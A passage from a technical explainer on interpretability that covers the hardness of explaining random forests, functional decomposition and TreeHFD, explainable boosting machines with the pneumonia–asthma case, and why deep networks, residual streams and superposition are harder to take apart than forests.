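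This shortcut fails when the forest outputs a class, because it then picks the class with the most votes instead of adding up the trees' outputs. Several papers had stated that exact Shapley values were easy to compute for random forests in general. In 2024, Huang and Marques-Silva pointed out that the proof assumed a numerical output, and showed that the problem is #P-hard for classifiers that use majority or weighted voting, including boosted trees. The heart disease example shows part of the argument. The scores add up to the forest's output minus its average output, so we can work out the average from the scores and the output. Here the average is 5/16, so five of the sixteen possible patients get a yes. A fast way to compute Shapley values would therefore also be a fast way to count the solutions of a logical formula encoded as a forest.

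Applied to the same forest, TreeSHAP's shortcut gives exact scores for the share of trees voting yes. They differ from the scores for the verdict:

| Patient's input | Score for the verdict | Score for the vote share |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 0.401 | 0.250 |
| Blocked arteries | 0.318 | 0.167 |
| Poor circulation | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Weight of 70 | −0.057 | −0.125 |

The patient's weight counts for three-quarters as much as blocked arteries in the vote share, but less than a fifth as much in the verdict. The weight decides tree 2's vote, but the other two trees outvote tree 2 anyway. A doctor who wants to know why the forest predicted heart disease could easily mistake the vote-share scores for the answer and overrate the patient's weight.

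### What the hardness results assume

All these lower bounds depend on unproved assumptions. The gaps between "polynomial" and the harder classes in the table require P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. This conjecture was still open in December 2026. For the smallest sufficient reason, the gap between one tree and many also requires the stronger assumption that NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ are different classes.

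The $m^k$ method is slow because the number of trees, $k$, is in the exponent. A method whose running time was some function of $k$ multiplied by a fixed power of the forest's size would be much better, but under another assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], no such method exists for checking sufficient reasons. However, in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) found methods of this kind that work when each tree also has few leaves of its rarer class, even if it has many of the other.

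A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that 3-SAT, the problem of solving formulas with three variables per clause, takes time exponential in the number of variables $n$. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, as Aaronson (2026) reported, grows roughly like $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$. The table of five queries didn't rely on this hypothesis. But the hypothesis implied FPT ≠ W[1], so we have lost one of the main reasons to believe that assumption, though it may still be true. Results that used the hypothesis directly, such as the usual arguments that the exponent in methods like $m^k$ can't shrink much, are no longer supported.

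The new algorithm makes little practical difference to explaining forests. For a formula with a million variables, it divides the exponent in the worst-case running time by about four, ignoring constants, and the running time is still astronomical.

### Most real forests are easier

Izza and Marques-Silva proved that even recognising a sufficient reason with no unnecessary inputs is hard in the worst case, but they also built a tool that usually finds one in under a second. Worst-case results concern the hardest forests that could exist, such as those that encode logic puzzles, and people do not train forests for that purpose.

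The tool translates the forest into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to such formulas. The solver looks for an input that matches the patient on certain features but gets a different prediction. If there isn't one, those features are a sufficient reason for the prediction. The tool can then try dropping each feature in turn, putting it back if the solver then finds such an input. For the heart disease patient, it can drop circulation and weight but has to keep blocked arteries and chest pain. None of the remaining features can be dropped, but a different set of features may give a shorter reason.

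They tested this on 32 datasets, using forests of 100 trees with depths from three to eight. On a 2-core laptop, explanations took less than a second on average for all but three datasets. One of the slow ones had 64 features and ten classes, and its forest became a formula with about 37,000 variables and 70,000 clauses. Explanations there took 2.8 seconds on average and 14.6 at most. The tool was also faster in 96% of cases than Anchor, a popular method that doesn't guarantee sufficient explanations.

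In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) went further and computed every sufficient reason for a decision and every smallest way to flip it. They first convert the forest into a circuit of AND and OR gates. To find the majority among 101 votes, the circuit sorts the votes with the yeses first and takes the 51st. A sorting circuit for up to 128 votes needs 1,471 comparisons, whereas the smallest single tree for a majority of 101 has about 4 × 10²⁹ leaves. Building these circuits took about seven seconds or less for forests of up to 100 trees, each at most four tests deep.

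A compact circuit reproduces the forest's decisions, but it doesn't make them easy to explain. Ji and Darwiche have to convert it into a larger form that a program can query quickly, and this conversion is the hard step. On a wine dataset, a forest of 25 trees with 403 nodes in total grew to an average of 2.6 million nodes per class, and each class took 53 minutes. For some datasets they used forests of only nine or ten trees. The program can then reuse the converted form for every decision, and listing all the sufficient reasons for a decision took under a second on average on 15 of the 19 datasets.

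On every dataset, the smallest change that flipped a decision involved fewer than two features on average. Finding that change is therefore usually easy in practice, because a program can try all the small changes. Ordyniak and colleagues show that this works for any model that computes its output quickly, with about $n^k$ attempts for changes to at most $k$ of $n$ yes/no inputs. With 34 inputs, there are 595 ways to change one or two. The worst case remains hard because some decisions might flip only after 15 changes, and there are far too many sets of 15 to try.

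### A fast explanation can still be too long

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, measured the length of the explanations that SAT-based tools produce. On ionosphere, a dataset of radar signals, the tool took 0.06 seconds to find a sufficient reason with no unnecessary features, and these reasons contained an average of 21.5 of the 34 features. Few people could see why 21 measurements together settle the outcome, even with a proof that they do.

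A decision can also have many sufficient reasons, which makes it unclear which one to give. In Ji and Darwiche's experiments, decisions on the same dataset had an average of 761 different sufficient reasons, from a forest of only 16 trees. All of them are correct, but two people given different ones may form different ideas of what mattered. On 13 of the 19 datasets, however, the average was below seven.

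Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva shorten the explanations by requiring the chosen features to keep the prediction the same for at least 95% of the ways to fill in the other features, rather than for all of them. This cut the average explanation from 21.5 features to 2.9 on the ionosphere dataset, and from 12.3 to 3.2 on a German credit dataset. But every combination of values counts equally toward the 95%, including combinations that never occur. If a bank tells an applicant that three features explain a refusal, the share of real applicants with those features who would also be refused could be higher than 95% or much lower.

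## Can a forest be summarised without following its trees?

A sufficient reason explains only one patient's prediction. A summary of the whole forest would describe its output for every patient, and it doesn't have to mention the trees. For the majority forest, one such summary is "yes when at least 11 of the 21 variables are yes". Finding a summary for a forest trained on real data requires a method.

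### Splitting the output into effects

Functional decomposition writes the output as a sum of effects of single inputs, pairs of inputs, and so on. There are many ways to do this, because any part of a pair's effect that depends on only one of the two inputs could also go into that input's own term. The Hoeffding decomposition, named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding and also called functional ANOVA, removes this freedom with an orthogonality condition:

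$$f(x) = \sum_{J} f_J(x_J), \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[f_J(X_J) \mid X_I\right] = 0 \ \text{ for every } I \subsetneq J$$

$J$ runs over all sets of inputs, and the term for the empty set is a constant. The condition requires each term to average zero when we know only some of its inputs. For example, the pair term for years and hits must average zero among players with the same number of years, so anything years alone can explain has to go into the term for years. If every combination of inputs can occur, only one decomposition meets this condition.

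When the inputs are independent, the terms are simple averages. The constant $f_0$ is the average output, and

$$f_i(x_i) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i] - f_0, \qquad f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i, x_j] - f_i(x_i) - f_j(x_j) - f_0$$

Suppose half of all baseball players pass the test on years and half pass the test on hits, independently. The average predicted log salary is then 5.738. Passing the test on years adds 0.631 and failing it subtracts 0.631. Passing the test on hits adds 0.185 and failing it subtracts 0.185. The pair term is +0.185 when the player passes both tests or fails both, and −0.185 otherwise. A second-year player with 130 hits fails the test on years and passes the test on hits, so his prediction is 5.738 − 0.631 + 0.185 − 0.185 = 5.107. The pair term cancels the 0.185 added for hits because the tree's prediction doesn't depend on hits for players who fail the test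 on years.

### Scores split more cleanly than verdicts

Suppose each variable in the three-tree majority forest is an independent coin toss. We write yes as +1 and no as −1 for both the variables and the verdict.

The average verdict is 0. If $x_1$ is yes, the verdict is yes three times out of four, which gives an average of ¾ − ¼ = ½, so the main effect of $x_1$ is $\tfrac12 x_1$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both yes, the verdict is always +1. The two main effects already add up to 1, which leaves nothing for a pair term. If they disagree, the average verdict is 0, and the main effects again add up to the right value. But when all three are yes, the main effects add up to 1.5 and the verdict is only 1, so the triple needs a term of −0.5. The full decomposition is

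$$\text{Maj}(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2x_3$$

Each of the four terms has a variance of ¼, so main effects account for 75% of the variance, pairs for none, and the triple for 25%. With coin-toss inputs, every term is a multiple of a product such as $x_1x_2x_3$, as Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*.

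The forest's vote total before the threshold, $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, consists entirely of main effects, so the interaction comes only from the threshold. With 21 trees, the main effects' share of the verdict falls to 65%. Triples account for 11%, and groups of five or more for the remaining 23%. There are 20,349 groups of five alone, so nobody could read the verdict's decomposition term by term.

It is therefore usually better to summarise a forest's score than its class decision. Boosted classifiers make this easy because they add up a score before applying a threshold. But a summary of the score can mislead someone who wants to know about the decision. In the heart disease example, the patient's weight mattered a good deal to the share of votes but very little to the class decision.

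### Correlated inputs

Real inputs are rarely independent. Older baseball players have usually spent more years in the major leagues, so even if a model uses only years played, its average output rises with age. The simple averages would show an effect of age, even though changing a player's recorded age would never change the model's prediction for him.

The orthogonality condition still works for correlated inputs, and under it age has no effect here. But the terms are no longer simple averages, and terms for different inputs can be correlated, so their variances may not add up to the total variance.

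Correlation also changes how much of the output counts as interaction. Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist (2026), in *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, use the function $x_1 + x_1x_2$, where both inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. With no correlation, the decomposition is just what the formula suggests. With correlation $\rho$, the input $x_2$ acquires a main effect of its own:

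$$f_2(x_2) = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(x_2^2 - 1)$$

The same amount appears in the term for $x_1$, and the pair term shrinks accordingly. At a correlation of 0.5, about 64% of the variance of the product $x_1x_2$ moves into the main effects. If the inputs are perfectly correlated, the product is $x_1^2$, and no interaction is left. The function is the same in all these cases. Two hospitals could run identical forests and get different decompositions because their patients differ.

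If some combinations of inputs never occur, there may be more than one valid decomposition. In the simplest case, two inputs are always equal, and the data can't show which of them should get the effect. Ferrere and colleagues derive an exact decomposition for inputs with a fixed set of categories and prove that it is unique when every combination can occur. Otherwise, several decompositions are valid, and they favour the simplest.

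### Estimating the terms from the trees

For a long time, nobody had a practical way to compute the Hoeffding decomposition of a forest with correlated inputs from a sample of data. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, provides one. TreeHFD processes one tree at a time:

1. It collects the thresholds that the tree uses on each input. They cut each input's range into intervals and each pair of inputs into rectangular cells. The baseball tree gives two intervals for years, two for hits, and four cells for the pair.
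2. It assigns an unknown value to every interval and cell. These values define the single-input and pair terms.
3. It finds the values by least squares. One part of the error measures how far the terms' sum is from the tree's prediction for each case in the sample. The other part measures how far the terms are from meeting the orthogonality condition.
4. It adds up the terms for each input and each pair across all the trees.

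Working tree by tree keeps the cells large. A single grid built from every threshold in the forest would consist mostly of empty cells. By default, TreeHFD leaves out interactions of three or more inputs, and it considers only pairs that occur together on some path of the tree.

Bénard tested it on XGBoost models for nine public datasets. In the table, "left out" is the share of the variance in the forest's output that the single-input and pair terms don't explain. "Overlap" is the largest correlation between a pair term and the term for one of its inputs, which the orthogonality condition requires to be zero. A dash means no pair term was large enough to count.

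| Dataset | Inputs | Outcome variance explained by XGBoost | Left out by TreeHFD | Overlap, TreeHFD | Overlap, TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 4 | 97% | 0.1% | – | 0.9 |
| Concrete | 8 | 94% | 0.4% | 0.003 | 0.33 |
| Abalone | 9 | 50% | 1% | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| California housing | 8 | 83% | 1% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Parkinson's | 19 | 96% | 1% | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Superconductivity | 81 | 92% | 1% | – | – |
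| Airfoil | 5 | 95% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Bike sharing | 8 | 87% | 3% | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| Nutrition | 7 | 20% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.43 |

Single inputs and pairs of inputs account for nearly all the variance in these forests' predictions. The power plant forest is almost exactly a sum of four curves, one for each input, which a person could understand at a glance. This is good evidence that a forest can compute a much simpler function than one would expect from its trees. However, the percentages are averages, so a summary that leaves out 1% of the variance could still be badly wrong about a few unusual cases. A summary limited to single inputs and pairs also isn't always short, since 81 inputs have 3,240 possible pairs.

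TreeHFD also copies the forest's mistakes. The nutrition forest explained only 20% of the variance in the outcome and had overfitted its training data, so someone who reads TreeHFD's curves as facts about nutrition would be misled.

TreeHFD's running time grows exponentially with tree depth. It took less than a minute for 100 boosted trees and 5,000 cases, but random forests usually have much deeper trees, which TreeHFD has to shorten first. It also requires a forest whose output is the sum or average of its trees' outputs. Causal forests, which estimate how much a treatment helps different patients, combine their trees in a ratio instead. To work around this, Patinier and colleagues either train a boosted forest to imitate the causal forest or change the causal forest so that it averages separate estimates from each tree.

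### TreeSHAP as a summary

Many people already use TreeSHAP to see how a forest depends on its inputs, by plotting the scores for many cases together. These scores mix the Hoeffding terms. When the inputs are independent, an input's Shapley value is its main effect plus half of each pair term it belongs to, a third of each triple term, and so on.

In the majority vote of three, $x_1$ gets ½ − ⅙ = ⅓ when all three variables are yes, and ½ + ⅙ = ⅔ when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are yes and $x_3$ is no. Its main effect is ½ in both cases. A plot of the scores for $x_1$ alone would therefore show two different scores when $x_1$ is yes, and the reader couldn't tell from it which other variables were responsible.

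An extension of TreeSHAP gives pairs of variables their own scores, which should separate main effects from interactions. Bénard compared it with TreeHFD on a forest that predicts California house prices. The TreeHFD curve for longitude has a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, while the TreeSHAP curve is noisy and barely shows it. TreeSHAP puts much of the effect into the interaction between longitude and latitude, which accounts for 16% of the variance in the forest's output, compared with 4% in TreeHFD. The TreeHFD curves also show that houses are cheaper in the north and east of the state, a pattern that is hidden in the interaction in TreeSHAP.

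TreeSHAP isn't always so far off. On the bike-sharing data, TreeSHAP and TreeHFD gave similar results, with peaks at commuting times on weekdays and in the middle of the day at weekends. In a simulation where Bénard knew the right answer, TreeSHAP was closer overall to the Hoeffding terms than to either of the two Shapley-based decompositions he compared it with. But as the number of cases rose from 1,000 to 10,000, TreeSHAP's total error stayed at about 1.2 or 1.3, while TreeHFD's fell from 0.55 to 0.14.

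### Short lists of rules

Some readers would rather have a few sentences than a curve for each input. Liu and colleagues reduced their 500-tree income model to ten rules. These explained 50% of the variation in incomes outside the training data, only five percentage points less than the full ensemble.

The method treats every node of every tree as a possible rule. The rule consists of the tests on the path from the top of the tree to that node, so it can stop well before a leaf. An optimisation program then picks a limited number of nodes and weights each one to minimise the squared error. It can't pick both a node and one below it. The main advance over RuleFit, an influential method from 2008, is that rules can stop early. RuleFit can keep or drop a rule but can't shorten it, so rules from deep trees stay long.

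On 25 datasets, the ten-rule models had a median loss of about 10% of the original ensemble's $R^2$, the share of variance explained. Liu and colleagues also tried the method on 21,023 admissions to intensive care, where the task was to predict the length of stay:

| Model | $R^2$ on new patients |
|---|---|
| Linear model (lasso) | 0.19 |
| Single decision tree | 0.21 |
| 1,000 boosted trees | 0.32 |
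| Ten extracted rules | 0.31 |

The ten rules work as a scorecard. A doctor starts from the average stay and adds the figure for each rule that applies. For instance, having more than 21 distinct diagnoses adds 1.86 days, and having seven or fewer subtracts 0.85.

The optimisation program fits the rules to the patients' actual stays, so the $R^2$ of 0.31 measures how well the rules predict those stays, not how closely they agree with the 1,000 trees. A hospital could reasonably replace the ensemble with the scorecard. But if it kept the ensemble, the scorecard might be a poor guide to why the ensemble predicted a long stay for a particular patient.

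In *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*, Hara and Hayashi (2016) instead fitted their rules to the ensemble's own output. On artificial data arranged like a two-by-two chessboard, XGBoost had divided the inputs into 744 regions. Four rules recovered the chessboard and raised the test error only from 0.01 to 0.02. On real data about the heating needs of buildings, four rules raised the test error from 0.22 to 20.19. A few rules can replace a forest only when the forest's function is simple, and the number of rules in the list doesn't show whether it is.

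Pruning can go much further when the goal is only a smaller model. Liu and colleagues made some ensembles up to a thousand times smaller while losing about 5% of their $R^2$, though the pruned ensembles could still be too large to read.

### Forests that are readable from the start

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) limits what the trees can combine before training starts. Each tree can use only one input, or two inputs from a short list of pairs, so the finished model has the form

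$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

For a yes/no outcome, $g$ is the logarithm of the odds. All the trees that test only age add up to a single curve for age, and those that test a given pair of inputs add up to a single heat map. In one of Bénard's simulations, the EBM was boosted for 25,000 rounds on six inputs, but a person would still read it as six curves and some heat maps. An ordinary forest is therefore hard to read more because of how its trees mix inputs than because of how many trees it has.

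*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) tested an early model of this kind. The algorithm first learns the single-input curves, then ranks every possible pair of inputs by how well it explains the remaining errors and adds the best pairs. The paper measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. For deaths from pneumonia, the model scored 0.858, slightly above boosted trees at 0.849 and a random forest at 0.846. For readmission to hospital within 30 days, it scored 0.783 and boosted trees scored 0.784.

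Results like these led to the common claim, repeated in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), that EBMs are about as accurate as XGBoost. Bénard writes more cautiously that they are quite often on par with boosted trees. An EBM can't model interactions among three or more inputs, so it should lose accuracy on data where they matter.

Unrestricted boosting is no longer the most accurate choice for tables. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared models on 51 datasets, tuning each method and combining several versions of it, and found that the best neural networks matched or beat boosted trees. *TabAbax* (2026) reports October 2026 rankings for 98 classification datasets. The top model had an Elo rating of 1,405, and the best boosted trees had 1,169. (In Elo, the chess rating system, a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss.) The top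 model is a tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance on many tables and then applied to new ones.

An EBM can also be too large to read as a whole. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, so Caruana and colleagues listed the terms that mattered most for each patient instead.

### The asthma problem

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system that learned readable rules found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

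The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. But a model that used the pattern to decide who should stay at home would have endangered those patients. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to fix that error, but not what other errors the networks might contain, so they chose logistic regression instead.

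Caruana and colleagues returned to the data two decades later, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. Their model had 56 terms, including ten for pairs of inputs, and its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, probably because those patients also got earlier or more intensive care. The original project had missed both of these patterns. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on this work, the researchers believe that the 1990s network had also learned the chest pain pattern, but nobody noticed because the rule-based system had no rule about it.

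The curves also exposed a problem in the data. The heart rate curve had an odd shape because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently treated those rates as normal and entered them as zero.

An expert can repair the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the overall level of risk. But when inputs are correlated, part of the asthma pattern could remain in other terms, such as the one for chronic lung disease.

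Whether the asthma term needs correcting depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) points out that the original model is right for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under the care they actually receive. It is wrong for deciding who gets that care. The term's curve isn't enough to decide whether to correct it, because it shows that asthma is associated with lower risk in the data but not why.

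The curves can also vary with the sample. Bénard trained an EBM on each half of the superconductivity data, and the two models had different curves for the same input. In his simulation, EBMs also gave small effects to two inputs that had no influence on the outcome but correlated with inputs that did. Each curve correctly described its own model, but not the process that generated the data.

### From effects back to trees

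The longitude curve for California adds up contributions from every tree that tests longitude, and no single tree contains it. The decomposition describes what the forest computes but not how its parts compute it, just as the two baseball trees made the same predictions in different ways.

That is enough to find the asthma problem, because a TreeHFD curve could reveal it in an ordinary boosted forest just as an EBM's curve did. It is less useful for fixing the problem. In an EBM, the asthma term is part of the model, and an expert can delete it. In an ordinary forest, a programmer could subtract the asthma curve from the output, but the trees would still combine asthma with other variables such as age and blood pressure. The programmer would also have to subtract every pair term that involves asthma, and any larger interactions left out of the summary would still affect the predictions.

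## Why is a deep network harder to take apart than a forest?

A programmer can find every place an ordinary forest uses asthma by searching its trees for tests on it. There may be many, but each has a plain meaning. In a deep network, only the first layer takes asthma as an input, and every later layer works on mixtures of asthma and the other inputs.

A neuron's effect also depends on the neurons after it. If the programmer adds 0.1 to a leaf in a boosted forest, the score rises by 0.1 for every patient who reaches that leaf, regardless of the other trees' outputs. If she adds 0.1 to a neuron's activation, the output may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which later neurons are active for that patient.

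### Adding functions and composing them

With a single input, a tree is a staircase. If it has $L$ leaves, it has at most $L$ steps and $L-1$ jumps. Adding trees together can't create a jump where none of them has one, so a forest of $K$ trees has at most

$$K(L-1) + 1$$

steps. For 100 trees with eight leaves each, that is 701.

A deep network composes functions instead, feeding the output of one into the next. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, showed how much difference this makes with a tent-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Two neurons can compute it for any $x$ between 0 and 1:

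$$m(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}\left(x - \tfrac12\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. An input of 0.3 gives 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, and an input of 0.7 gives 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6. The result is again between 0 and 1, so a second layer of two neurons can apply the same calculation to it, and a third layer can follow. Starting from 0.3, successive layers give 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and so on.

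The first layer folds the interval in half, so that 0.3 and 0.7, for example, both come out as 0.6. Whatever the later layers do to the left half, they also do to the right half in mirror image. Each further layer folds the interval again and doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph. $n$ layers make $2^n$ pieces, so ten layers of two neurons each make 1,024. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) describe this as reusing pieces of computation exponentially often in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*.

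Suppose a network output above ½ counts as a yes. The last column shows how many trees a forest needs to produce the same classifications as the network.

| Layers | Neurons | Straight pieces | Eight-leaf trees needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 147 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 149,797 |

Even approximating a deep network can require a very large forest. In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) proved a more general result that covers boosted trees and any number of inputs. In one case, the network has 62 layers and 93 neurons, and any weighted sum of trees with up to 134 million nodes in total differs from it by at least 1/64 on average.

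This network is easy to understand, though, because all ten layers apply the same fold, and describing those layers is far better than listing 1,024 pieces. Composition makes it hard to interpret some of the parts without the others. In the tenth layer, one of the two neurons is active whenever the number it receives is above ½. This happens on 256 separate intervals of $x$, and finding them requires the other nine layers. The first layer's output is no easier to interpret alone. The later folds multiply a tiny change in it by 512, and whether the network's output rises or falls depends on $x$. Training doesn't normally produce ten copies of one simple layer, so in a real network a person would have to work out each layer separately.

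### A network can be rewritten as a tree

A ReLU neuron outputs zero when it is off and its weighted sum when it is on. Once we know which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. A decision tree can therefore reproduce the network by testing whether each neuron is on, in turn, and putting the matching formula at each leaf.

For two layers of the tent function, the first test is whether $x$ is above ½. If it isn't, the second test is whether $x$ is above ¼, and if it is, the second test is whether $x$ is below ¾. The four leaves are:

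- $x$ up to ¼: $4x$
- from ¼ to ½: $2 - 4x$
- from ½ to ¾: $4x - 2$
- above ¾: $4 - 4x$

Both second tests come from the same neuron, which tests whether its own input is above ½. To reproduce it, the tree needs a separate test on $x$ for each half of the interval. With ten layers, the tree would need 512 different tests on $x$ to reproduce one neuron in the last layer. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses the same fact to represent a tree with a network. $M$ neurons are enough for a tree with $2^M$ leaves because the branches share parameters.

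*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network (one without loops) has an exactly equivalent decision tree. But the full tree has one level per neuron, and the number of nodes doubles at each level. The tree's tests are also much harder to read than "fewer than 117.5 hits", because each one compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold, and the weights for a given neuron change from branch to branch.

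Most of those branches never occur in practice. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, counted the combinations of on and off neurons that inputs can actually produce. For random weights, their estimate of the average number is

$$\frac{(\text{neurons})^{\text{inputs}}}{(\text{inputs})!}$$

and it doesn't depend on depth. For 60 neurons and two inputs, this gives 1,800, compared with about 10¹⁸ conceivable combinations. They checked it on networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits, by counting combinations along two-dimensional slices through the space of images. The count stayed near the estimate throughout training, even when they gave the networks random labels to memorise.

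The tent network is therefore very unusual. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) gives one reason. The network uses few neurons, but the size of its weights, suitably measured, has to grow exponentially with the number of layers. By that measure, depth gives little or no advantage for the function this network computes.

Even so, the tree for an ordinary network is usually far too large to read. With 1,000 neurons and ten inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's formula gives about 3 × 10²³ combinations. When the inputs outnumber the neurons, as they often do for images, their bound is $2^{\text{neurons}}$, the total number of possible combinations.

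Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, avoid most of this growth by building only the branches that their data reach. They extrapolate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. An earlier algorithm would need more than 10²³ gigabytes. The smaller tree matches the network on every case in the data, but a new case may need a branch that was never built. Monke and colleagues had hoped for models that people could interpret directly, but concluded that the trees were "too complex to understand". They instead use the trees to calculate importance scores for the inputs.

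Converting a network into an exactly equivalent tree also requires piecewise linear activation functions. Most transformers use smooth ones, and their attention heads multiply activations together, so a tree could only approximate these models.

### Residual networks and the comparison with ensembles

Some deep networks can lose a part with little harm, much as a forest can lose a tree. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input:

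$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

A transformer's residual stream works the same way. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) points out that data can either pass through a block or skip it, so a network of $n$ blocks contains $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting a block removes only the half of the paths that pass through it. A network without these skips has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

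They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They deleted one block at a time from a trained residual network of 54 blocks. Accuracy changed modestly when the deleted block was one of a few that shrink the image, and not noticeably otherwise. When they deleted any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skips, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

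Veit and colleagues also deleted several blocks at once and shuffled the order of others. In both cases the error rose gradually, as it would in an ensemble losing members. Deleting ten blocks raised the error from about 6% to around 20%, though they call this a slight drop in performance. Deleting 20 blocks caused a severe drop.

The "relatively shallow" in their title comes from a measurement of the gradient, the signal training uses to adjust the weights. Almost all of the gradient came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the paths. They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so it learned mainly from short paths. The new network got 5.96% of cases wrong, compared with 6.10% for the full network, which isn't a significant difference.

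However, the paths are not separate models like the trees in a forest. For three blocks, the output is

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3(y_2)$$

This is a sum of four terms, although there are eight paths. Because $f_2$ is nonlinear, its output doesn't divide into a share for $y_0$ and a share for $f_1(y_0)$. A path therefore has no output of its own that we could write down, as we can with tree 63's contribution to a forest's vote. Veit and colleagues acknowledge that residual networks aren't strict ensembles.

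Later experiments found similar robustness in language models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion test on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other single layer barely worsened its next-token predictions. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) tested Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer but has a residual stream, on picking the right name to complete a sentence. The researchers repeatedly removed whichever layer mattered least, and could take out about half the layers with little loss of accuracy. They found the same robustness in GPT-2 small, an early transformer. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests that training forms ensembles of shallow sub-networks in language models, as Veit and colleagues proposed for image models.

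The deletions show that such models can do without many of their layers on typical text or on one task, but not that the layers work independently. Some behaviours are known to need several layers in sequence. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated phrase by finding what followed the same token last time. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that has marked each token with the one before it, and fails without it. An average over ordinary text could easily hide such a failure. Other components can also make up for a deleted one, in which case the deletion understates what that component was doing.

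Models also differ in how they use their layers. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) found that the middle layers of transformers are somewhat uniform but not redundant. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that one of the models it examined used all of its layers.

### Superposition

Composition makes a neuron hard to interpret without the layers around it. But many neurons are confusing even to a researcher who can run the whole network and see which inputs activate them, because these "polysemantic" neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. An ordinary forest has no equivalent, since each test uses a single input variable.

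*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and a layer may have to represent far more features than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do this by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap.

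To show that this can happen, they trained a very small network to squeeze a list of $n$ features, $x$, into $m$ numbers and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction for one feature. Each off-diagonal entry of $W^\top W$ measures how much one feature leaks into the reading for another, and is zero when their directions are at right angles. Each artificial feature is usually zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

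The network had to store five features in two dimensions, where only two directions can be at right angles to each other. When the features were active most of the time, it stored the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it stored all five. If they were also equally important, their directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart.

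Suppose all five directions have length 1 and there is no bias. The overlap then makes neighbouring features interfere with each other by cos 72° = 0.31, and features two places apart by cos 144° = −0.81. The table shows what the network recovers when the active features have a value of 1.

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
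| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

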